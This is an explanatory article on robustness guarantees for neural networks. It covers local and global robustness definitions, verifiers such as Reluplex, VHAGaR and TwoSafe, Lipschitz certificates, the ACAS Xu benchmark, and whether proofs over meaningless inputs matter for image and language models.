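# Robustness guarantees over every possible input: whether they mean anything for image and language models, and what can replace them

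## What a guarantee over every possible input claims

A robustness guarantee is a proven statement that a machine-learning model's behaviour stays within stated limits when its input changes. Interest in such proofs grew in the 2010s, after researchers showed that an accurate image classifier could give a wrong answer when an image was changed too slightly for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule out more such inputs, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, but a proof can cover them all at once. The most ambitious kind of guarantee, called global or whole-domain, covers every input the model can accept. For an image model, this domain is every array of pixel values of a given size. For a language model, it is every sequence of tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary) up to a given length. Almost everything in these domains is noise, and researchers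 disagree about whether a guarantee that includes the noise is worth having.

### Local and global robustness

In a proof, a trained network is a fixed function N that takes a list of numbers and returns another. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on checking compressed networks, uses digit classifiers as a benchmark. Their input is 784 grey values and their output is ten scores, one for each digit; the digit with the highest score is the answer. A language model is also such a function, taking a sequence of tokens and returning a score for each possible next token. The function is defined for every input, sensible or not, so a digit classifier returns ten scores for television static just as it does for a handwritten 7.

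A network is locally robust at an input x if, for a fixed small distance ε, every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε gets the same answer as x. This norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel of an image can change by up to ε at the same time.

Global robustness drops the fixed x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave an early formal version, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a form of it that is now common. Take a box Ω, which sets a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate. The network is (ε, δ)-globally robust in its output number ℓ if

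for all y and ŷ in Ω: ‖y − ŷ‖∞ ≤ ε implies |N_ℓ(y) − N_ℓ(ŷ)| ≤ δ.

Here ε is the input tolerance and δ the output tolerance (some papers swap the two letters). Both inputs now vary, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs on which the property fails. The definition limits how far a score can move, but it allows the answer to change. A requirement that the answer never change would fail near any boundary between two classes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to the 2017 definition in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*. Other whole-domain properties concern one input at a time, for example that a controller never gives a certain command.

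Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂)
h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂)
output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

The output at (0, 0) is 0, and with ε = 0.1 no permitted change raises it above 0.125. The output can change faster in other parts of the box. Where both hidden units and the output are positive, the output equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises it from 0.5 to 0.7. No permitted change anywhere in the box alters the output by more than this 0.2, so the network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust. This global bound can't be inferred from the local one at the origin.

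### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a domain and a property, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. A method is sound if the bounds it gives are always true, though they may be loose. A typical sound method passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. At each non-linear unit, it replaces the unit's true behaviour with a simpler shape that contains it, so the final range always includes every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot.

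The small network shows how much looseness can matter. Its output can move by at most 0.2. A method that tracks the difference between the two inputs through every layer certifies a bound of 0.275, while a cruder method that bounds the two computations separately certifies 1.5. The cruder bound is sound but vacuous, because the output always lies between 0 and 1.25, so no two outputs could differ by 1.5.

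A loose bound can also prevent a verifier from confirming a property that holds. If the requirement is δ = 0.25 and the network meets it, a verifier whose best bound is 0.275 cannot confirm this, and may return a pair of inputs that appears to break the property. Running the network on the pair shows that it does not. Fukuda and colleagues' program then splits the problem into cases on which the approximation is tighter, and repeats until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

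Exact methods avoid false alarms, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, handles networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two cases, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. When Wang and colleagues computed exact global robustness, neither Reluplex nor a standard optimisation program finished within 24 hours on a network of 64 hidden units. Their own approximate method handled 5,824 units in about three and a half hours, and its bounds were less than three times the largest change that a search for bad inputs could find. That is useful progress, though a network of that size is tiny beside a modern language model. Reluplex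 also computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

### Where whole-domain properties came from

Checking a network on its whole domain makes most sense for small controllers. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which decides whether an aircraft should turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first stored the decisions in a table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table has 120 million states and takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They train neural networks to approximate it in a thousandth of the space. The version that verification researchers adopted has 45 networks of 300 hidden units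 each, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five outputs, which score the possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The five inputs are physical quantities, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give the ranges in which the system should operate:

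| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π | π |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π | π |
| Own speed | 100 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s |

Nearly every point in this box describes an encounter that could happen, such as an intruder five miles off, ahead and to the left, crossing at 700 feet per second. A guarantee for every input is therefore roughly a guarantee for every encounter.

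Engineers can therefore interpret a failure. Katz and colleagues checked whether the networks would ever rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder was distant and much slower, and 35 of the 36 networks they tested did. These failures were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample showed that a network disagreed with the original table, and the remedy was to retrain it. Only one of the study's ten properties covered the entire box. It required that the network for a large vertical separation never advise a strong turn, and Reluplex ran out of time checking it.

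These networks have remained a benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turned the ten properties into 186 problems and allowed under two minutes for each, while the original runs had taken from seconds to days. The competition reached its seventh edition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

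With only five inputs, checking every case is also an option. Bak and Tran describe a scheme that rounds each input to one of a fixed set of values before the network runs, so a proof needs only one run per combination. With 256 values per input there are 256⁵ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer evaluating a billion a second would finish in under twenty minutes. The scheme works only when the number of inputs is small.

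Even in this favourable case, a whole-domain proof is only as useful as the property it proves. A property of single pieces of advice does not establish that the aircraft avoid each other, because the system keeps issuing new advice as they move. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to see whether any legitimate starting position led to one. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. The lookup tables that the networks imitate are imperfect too. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) checked safety properties on the original tables and found genuine violations, which did not match what verifiers had proved about the networks.

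### How large the domains of images and text are

Image and text models have far more possible inputs than ACAS Xu. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the standard handwritten-digit images, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

If each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived had written one digit every second for a hundred years, they would have produced fewer than 10²¹ images. If the classifier were then proved locally robust around every one of those images, for changes of up to two grey levels in each pixel, each proof would cover at most 5⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10⁵⁴⁸, because each pixel could take at most five values. All the proofs together would cover at most one part in 10¹³¹⁹ of the domain. Even this many local proofs would fall far short of a global guarantee. The same calculation shows that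 very little of a global guarantee concerns images that resemble digits.

Text gives larger numbers. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰¹, sequences of 1,000 tokens. Newer models have larger vocabularies and accept much longer inputs. A standard result of information theory is that if text carries an average of H bits per token, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ᴴ typical sequences of this length account for nearly all the text that anyone would meet. A token picked at random from the vocabulary carries 15.6 bits. If real text carries 3 bits per token, which is an illustrative figure and not a measurement, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³, typical sequences, and they make up about one part in 10³⁸⁰⁰ of the domain.

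The conclusion hardly depends on the figure of 3 bits per token. With 1 bit the share would be one part in 10⁴⁴⁰⁰, and with 5 bits one part in 10³²⁰⁰. Some meaningful text may also not be typical, such as a prompt in a rare dialect or a pasted error log. But even if including such text made the set a trillion trillion times larger, the exponent would fall by only 24.

### The dispute, and the weaker guarantees on offer

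Critics of whole-domain guarantees say that for such models the proof mostly covers inputs that never occur. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) make this case from within the verification field in *VeriFlow*. When they asked a conventional verifier for a digit image that a classifier labels 0 or 9 with low confidence, it returned meaningless noise. Defenders answer that a proof over every input also covers the inputs that matter, including future ones that nobody can list in advance, and that an attacker can choose a meaningless input if it works. Both sides can accept the counts above, but they disagree about whether being rare in normal use makes an input irrelevant to safety.

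Several weaker guarantees are meant to keep part of the benefit. A domain-relative guarantee is a proven statement about every input in a stated subset of the domain. For example, Abu Zaid and colleagues train a generative model, one that produces new examples resembling its training data, and use it to define a region of typical images for the verifier to search. A distribution-relative guarantee bounds the probability of failure when inputs come from a stated probability distribution. A developer can also leave the inputs unrestricted and limit the outputs instead, either by bounding what the model can produce or by letting it decline to answer, which is called abstention.

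How useful a robustness guarantee is depends on what it has to support. Often that is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The guarantee can supply one step of that argument if its domain and tolerances fit the setting.

Wang and colleagues built an argument of this kind for a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance between them from a camera image of 24 by 48 pixels, and an analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. The verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of full brightness moves the estimate by at most 0.0568, for any image whose pixels each lie between a set lower and upper bound. The network's error on unaltered images was at most 0.0730. The two add up to 0.1298,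 which is within the margin. The error also stayed within the margin in more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving, but with changes of 10/255 about 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state. Only the 0.0568 is a proven bound. The 0.0730 is the worst error on a dataset, so the conclusion about safety still depends on how well that dataset represents what the camera sees on the road.

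## Stating a global property that a useful model can satisfy

The proof for the simulated car limited how far one number, a distance estimate, could move. Many models choose among a fixed set of answers instead, and for them the obvious thing to prove is that no small change to an input ever alters the answer. If class(x) is the class to which the network gives its highest score on input x, the property is

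for all x and x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(x′).

Every classifier that gives more than one answer breaks it.

### Why the plain property fails

Suppose a classifier labels one image a 7 and another a 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. No pixel differs by more than 1 between the two images, so ten equal steps of a permitted size lead from the 7 to the 1. The label must change at one of these steps, and the images on either side of that step are a counterexample to robustness on every input. With a tolerance of 2/255, the same argument takes 128 steps. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) both make this point in terms of the decision boundary, the set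 of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. Some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and a tiny change carries them across.

The chain argument applies only when repeated changes can turn any input into any other. Blacking out the nine central pixels of an image doesn't affect a classifier that ignores them, and such a classifier may still read digits well. But repeated changes of up to ε in every pixel can turn any image into any other, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label can be robust to them at every input.

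For text, each step in the chain replaces one token, so at most n steps turn any prompt of n tokens into any other. Suppose each word is one token, and a filter allows "How do I make a carrot cake?" but blocks "How do I make a pipe bomb?" Replacing "carrot" with "pipe" gives "How do I make a pipe cake?", and then replacing "cake" with "bomb" gives the second prompt. The filter's decision must change at one of these two steps, whether it allows or blocks the intermediate prompt. The same holds for any decision that is not constant over all prompts of a given length, and including insertions and deletions extends the argument to prompts of different lengths.

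With images, the flip may fall on an ambiguous picture halfway between a 7 and a 1, where either answer would do, but with text the user often needs the answer to change. "Is this dose safe for an adult?" and "Is this dose safe for an infant?" differ by one word, and a model that always gave both the same answer would be dangerous. The smallest possible change to a prompt is one token, which can reverse the prompt's meaning, whereas a person cannot see a change of two grey levels in an image. Requiring that no single replacement ever alter a model's answer is therefore undesirable as well as impossible.

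### Repairs that leave room for a boundary

The (ε, δ) definition given earlier lets the class change, but only for inputs where the highest score leads the second highest by at most 2δ. Each score moves by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.2, an input with a lead of 0.5 keeps its class, while one with a lead of 0.3 may not.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build their definition on this lead, which they call the class confidence:

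C(x, c) = N_c(x) − (the highest score of any other class).

It is positive exactly when the network puts x in class c. The network is globally robust for class c at threshold γ if

for all x and every permitted change of x into x′: C(x, c) ≥ γ implies class(x′) = c.

Inputs near a boundary have a small lead, so the condition does not apply to them. The aim is to find the smallest γ for which the statement holds, called the minimal globally robust bound. The permitted change can be a small change to every pixel, a change in brightness, contrast or position, a rotation, or a square painted over part of the image. A variant forbids only changes into a named class, since a designer may tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. The bounds can differ widely between target classes. On one digit network, with a small black square at the centre of the image, an image classified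 as a 5 with a lead above 2 can never be reclassified as a 4, but ruling out a 0 requires a lead above 13.

Athavale and colleagues measure confidence as a probability. Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, z_k into positive numbers that add up to 1 by setting the i-th number to e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ). The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. Their 2024 definition, now called asymmetric, is

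for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′).

A probability above τ requires a lead of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in the scores, which is about 2.2 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent, so the two measures of confidence are closely related.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relax the condition by requiring confidence at both inputs:

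for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′).

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95 per cent confidence, and a change to a few pixels makes it "cat" with 60 per cent. With τ at 80 per cent, the asymmetric condition counts this as a failure and the symmetric one does not. A network with a single input x and the two scores x and 0 also satisfies the symmetric condition but fails the asymmetric one when τ is 75 per cent and x can change by up to 1.5. Its confidence exceeds 75 per cent only when x is above 1.0986 or below −1.0986. These two regions are 2.197 apart, so no allowed change leads from one to the other, and the symmetric condition holds. The asymmetric condition fails because a change of 1.5 takes x from 1.1, in a confident region, to −0.4, where the predicted class is different and the confidence is about 60 per cent.

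The symmetric condition protects a user only if the system declines to act on answers below the confidence threshold. Otherwise, an attacker can change a high-confidence "dog" to a low-confidence "cat" without violating the guarantee, and the system will act on "cat".

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, make declining part of the model. They add one output, written ⊥, which stands for abstention. Writing F(x) for the model's answer, which may be ⊥, they require

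for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥ or F(x) = F(x′).

A classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less satisfies this exactly when it satisfies the symmetric condition, so the two definitions express the same idea. The chain from the 7 to the 1 no longer yields a contradiction, because the model can output ⊥ along the way. The chain still shows that a model giving two or more answers must abstain in a band at least ε wide between any two classes.

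Training can push an image model's abstention band into pictures that nobody would send, but a text filter's band covers ordinary questions. If the guarantee covers replacing one word, the filter must abstain on both the pipe cake and the carrot bomb, which does little harm. But it also cannot answer "How do I poison rats?" and refuse "How do I poison people?", since they differ by one word, so it must abstain on at least one. Many pairs of everyday prompts are this close.

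### Guarantees that hold for empty reasons

A model that always abstains satisfies the definition of Leino and colleagues for every ε, as they point out, and a classifier that gives the same answer to every input satisfies even the plain property. A less obvious trick works for the confidence conditions. Dividing all the final scores of a digit classifier by 1,000 leaves every answer unchanged but moves the probabilities close to 10 per cent each. Unless the original scores differed by hundreds, no input then reaches a confidence of 60 per cent, so at τ = 0.6 neither confidence condition ever applies and the network satisfies both for any ε. The same division makes any output tolerance δ a thousand times easier to meet.

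A developer who offers one of these guarantees therefore needs to show how often it applies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do this in two ways. They divide each bound by the highest confidence that any input at all can reach, which cancels the effect of rescaling, and they report the highest confidence that an image in the dataset reaches on the same scale. Some of their results for networks that read handwritten digits, averaged over pairs of digits, are:

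| Units in the network | Permitted change | Minimal bound, % of highest possible confidence | Highest confidence in the dataset, % | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57 to 58 | 73 | 3.9 |
| 100 | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80 to 81 | 73 | 0.4 |
| 550 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23 to 44 | 30 | 180 |
| 2,077 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25 | 42 | 4.9 |
| 2,077 | rotation by 10° | 79 | 42 | 1.6 |
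| 2,077 | shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 99 | 42 | 3.5 |

With changes of 0.05, the smallest network's guarantee covers at least some real digits. With changes of 0.1, the bound is higher than the network's confidence on even the clearest digit in the dataset, so the guarantee, though true, covers none of them. The guarantees for rotation and shift on the largest network also cover none. Even a bound slightly below the highest confidence may cover only one image. The high bounds do not show that real digits are fragile, because the inputs that force a bound up may be noise, and a search among the dataset's own images finds much lower values.

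Athavale and colleagues (2026) warn of the same risk. Their program checks whether any of a few points in the domain reaches the required confidence. It found such points for every network they tested except the one from ACAS Xu, so the proofs for that network may concern confidence levels that no input reaches.

To rule out these empty cases, Leino and colleagues measure the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and for which it can prove that no change within the stated distance alters the answer. A model that always abstains scores zero, and one that always answers "7" scores about 10 per cent on handwritten digits. Their model reached 63 per cent on the digits for changes of total size up to 1.58, where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of 1.58 spread evenly over the image is about 14 grey levels out of 255 on every pixel.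 The guarantee covers every possible image, but the evidence that it is useful comes from a sample of real ones, so somebody still has to decide which inputs matter.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

The model of Leino and colleagues needs no search for counterexamples, because its guarantee follows from a cap on how fast its outputs can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v,

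where the size of a change is again the square root of the sum of squares. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the rule that makes this useful for networks. If one layer stretches differences by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁K₂. A ReLU layer has constant 1, and the constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a cap for the whole network, valid on every input.

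In the earlier two-input network, the first matrix lengthens every vector by a factor of √1.25 and the second by at most √2, so the bound is √2.5, or about 1.58. This bound is exact because the output increases at that rate where all the units are active. Usually the product is higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

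Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate. If the vector of scores has constant L and the top score leads by m, no change smaller than

r = m / (L√2)

alters the class. An input change of size r moves the scores by at most Lr, and the cheapest way to erase the lead is to lower the winner by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2, a movement of m/√2.

Suppose a digit network scores an image 3.1 for "7" and 1.7 for "1", with every other digit lower, so that m = 1.4. If L = 1, then r is about 0.99, and changing all 784 pixels by nine grey levels each would not alter the answer. If L = 50, then r is about 0.02, and the certificate covers little more than a change of one grey level in 25 pixels. The lead is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the lead alone how large a change the certificate covers.

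Leino and colleagues turn this into a rule for abstaining. Suppose the network gives class i the score N_i(x), K_i is an upper bound on how fast that score can change, and j is the winning class. For every other class i, they compute N_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)ε, which allows for the worst input change of size ε. The model abstains if any of these values reaches the winning score. Running the rule with ε/2 makes the model globally robust at ε. To see why, take two inputs at most ε apart on which the model does not abstain. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the original network gives it the same class as each input, and the two inputs must therefore share a class. The guarantee covers images of static as well as digits, and checking an input takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network.

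The difficulty moves into training, because a network trained in the usual way tends to have a huge constant and tiny certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a decade of methods that keep each layer's constant at 1. These are combined with training objectives that reward a large lead, since a network with constant 1 and small leads gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, using a single global constant need not reduce the number of points that can be certified. If a network's behaviour near each of a finite set of points is enough to certify them, some other classifier certifies the same points with one constant for the whole domain, though training may not find it. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, the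 certificate guarantees that it is also wrong about every image nearby.

### Attention, and classifiers of text

Language models rely on attention, in which each token's new value is a weighted average over the tokens and the weights come from multiplying tokens with each other. Take two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, and set all the learned weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

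w·b + (1 − w)·a, where w = e^(ab) / (e^(ab) + e^(a²)).

At a = 0 this value rises with a at the rate 1/2 + b²/4. The rate is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, and it grows without limit as b increases, so no Lipschitz constant exists. This happens because one input controls how much weight another receives. In a real language model the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so the rate must have some cap, but the cap can be so large that the certified changes are close to zero. Researchers have either replaced the product with a squared distance, whose cap grows with the length of the text, or substituted capped versions of every component. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built on attention, that has been certified for changes as large as those certified for convolutional image networks.

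The text classifiers that researchers have certified this way are simpler. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies convolutional networks that read text character by character. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Earlier exact methods could not handle insertions and deletions because they assumed an input of fixed length. Even for replacements, a box of numbers that encloses every possible one also contains every sentence of that length, so most of those methods allowed only swaps between listed synonyms.

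Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure changes inside the network with a distance that applies to sequences of different lengths, compute a constant for each layer, and multiply the constants to bound the effect of a single-character edit. If the chosen class leads every other class by at least g, and each edit can shrink a lead by at most G, then g/G edits, rounded down, cannot change the answer. A lead of 2.3 with G = 1 certifies two edits. On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the network was correct and provably unaffected by any single edit for 38.80 per cent of the articles, and by any two edits for 13.93 per cent. The proofs took at most a ten-thousandth of the time of earlier methods. A guarantee against two typing errors does not cover an attacker who can rewrite a sentence. These networks also only choose a label, and limits on what a model can write need another kind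 of proof.

### What verifiers can handle now

Unlike Lipschitz certificates, a verifier does not need a network trained for the purpose, but it takes far more computation. VHAGaR, a verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, writes the search for the minimal bound as an optimisation problem. The problem includes two copies of the network, one for an unknown image and one for the changed image, and a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit whose state is not known in advance. The solver looks for the most confident image that a permitted change pushes into another class. Each image it finds raises the lower bound on the answer, and each set of cases it rules out lowers the upper bound, so stopping early still gives an interval that contains the answer. To speed this up, VHAGaR works out in advance how the units in the two copies constrain each other, and it starts with an attack that searches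 for confident failures from thousands of images at once.

The networks had between 20 and 2,077 units, and each pair of classes had a limit of three hours on a large server. The average gap between the two bounds was 1.9. It was 154.7 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, after Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted Marabou to the same task. In their tables, all of Marabou's upper bounds exceed 100 per cent of the highest confidence that any input can reach, so they certify nothing. The run times above suggest that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. The 550-unit network used its full three hours on the change of 0.05 and the 2,077-unit one needed five minutes, while a 20-unit network also ran out of time when the permitted change was in contrast.

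Confidence expressed as a probability had been harder to verify. The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues had handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units. Their 2026 program, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. The difficulty is to describe all pairs within ε of each other without including pairs that do not qualify. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

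x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

with a, b and c each between −1 and 1. The shared term moves both inputs across the range, the other two separate them by at most 0.1, and every permitted pair appears. When the bounds are too loose, the program splits one of these terms in half and tries again. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold τ that it proved within two hours, among those tried:

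| Task of the network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric, lowest τ | Symmetric, lowest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar-exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

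The strongest result is for the activity network, which infers from body-worn sensors whether someone is walking or standing. The proof covers the whole normalised input space and took about eleven seconds for the symmetric condition at τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, which is one two-hundredth of each sensor's range. At τ = 0.6 the program found a real counterexample. Training this network with a penalty that favours small weights helped. The collision-avoidance result is weaker than it looks, even aside from the doubt about attainable confidence. It leaves both angles free but restricts the distance and the two speeds to less than a tenth of their ranges, where the intruder is distant and much slower. Even so, the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 took almost two hours and about 169,000 splits.

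In June 2026, then, a network of 500 ReLU units was large for this kind of proof. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has about 4.7 million units in its feed-forward layers (96 layers of 49,152 units each), more than 9,000 times as many. Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading 2026 models. The gap is even larger than these counts suggest, because a language model applies all its units at each position in the text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a verifier would have to track 4.7 billion unit values, and twice that for a pair of prompts. It would also have to handle the products inside attention, which neither VHAGaR nor TwoSafe is built to do.

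## Deciding whether meaningless inputs matter to the claim

A verifier for a language model would spend almost all of its effort on token sequences that nobody will ever type. Whether that effort is wasted depends on where the system's inputs come from.

### The objection and the reply

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that it is unnecessary to check a network on every input. People train a network when they have examples but can't write down the right answer for every input. The examples come from some process in the world, such as customers writing digits on cheques, which produces some inputs often and others practically never. They suggest it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. Training also depends on chance, so it is very unlikely to produce a network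 that behaves correctly on every input. They conclude that the probability of failure is what matters, so one failing input is not enough to reject a network.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, apply similar reasoning to counterexamples. Inputs drawn evenly from the whole space don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so a failure on one of them may not be a failure on a real case. Local guarantees have a milder form of this problem, since the neighbourhood of a real image can also contain meaningless images. Li and colleagues call a network globally robust if it resists changes on all *meaningful* inputs. "Globally robust" can therefore refer to every possible input or only to meaningful ones, and an assessor needs to check which a developer has in mind.

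Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that a verifier could in theory work on meaningful inputs alone, but it would need a formal description of them, and generally none exists. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) ran into the same obstacle in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They wanted to verify a digit reader on all "reasonable" inputs, found that set too hard to define, and settled for small neighbourhoods of the images in a test set. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead use the whole domain as an over-approximation, which contains the meaningful inputs however they are defined.

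A formal description is easier to write for tables of data. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, check networks of logic gates that classify people from a row of attributes, for example by income. The network reads each number as a run of ones followed by zeros, and each category as a group of bits containing a single one. A number stored in 20 bits has only 21 valid patterns out of about a million. The verifier considers only valid rows, so it never returns a counterexample that puts one person in two categories at once. A valid row can still describe a person who could hardly exist. Restricting the check to valid inputs doesn't help with images, since every array of pixel values is a valid image.

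### What a proof settles and what a failed proof leaves open

Let M be the set of meaningful inputs, Ω the whole domain and P the property. Nobody can say exactly where M ends, but it lies inside Ω, so

if P(x) holds for every x in Ω, then P(x) holds for every x in M.

If P fails at some point of Ω, it does not follow that P fails on M, because the point may lie outside M. Someone has to look at the point and decide. The same reasoning applies to properties of pairs, because a proof over all pairs includes every pair made of a real image and an altered copy of it.

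The objection therefore does little to weaken a proof that succeeds. A critic who thinks static is irrelevant can disregard the part of the proof about static, and the part about digits still holds. But static can weaken what is proven, because a single confident failure anywhere in the domain raises the confidence threshold above which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen can prove robustness. If static raised their thresholds for rotation above the confidence of every digit in the dataset, including it leaves the developer with no guarantee about digits.

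Whether a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines certifiers for globally robust networks, the kind that Leino and colleagues train. These programs need the largest factor by which each layer's matrix can lengthen a vector. Many estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures the stretching each time. The estimates approach the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the estimates starting from (0.1, 1) are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98, and the true value is 2. A program that stopped at 1.19 would certify changes 68 per cent larger than it should. Tobler and colleagues show that an attacker could exploit unsound certifiers,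 and they wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check that a program meets its specification.

General-purpose verifiers have numerical problems too. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), the annual verification competition uses a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance. The paper offers test cases whose correct answers are proved mathematically, so no vote is needed.

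When a proof fails, the verifier may have found a realistic counterexample, a meaningless one, or none at all. Qin and colleagues tested a system that adds pairs of handwritten digits and measured how often their method could neither prove the property nor find a counterexample. This happened in about 13 per cent of test cases when each pixel could change by up to 6/255, and in less than 1.5 per cent when the limit was 2/255.

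A larger domain makes this outcome more likely. Athavale and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Over the whole box, x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative, so the method must enclose both cases in one shape, which gives an output range of 0 to 3. The true output never exceeds 2. If the output must stay below 2.5, the network meets the requirement, but one pass of the method can't prove it. Suppose that in real use x₁ is always at least 0.8 and x₂ at most 0.2. Then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, the output is 2x₁, and a single pass gives the exact range, 1.6 to 2.

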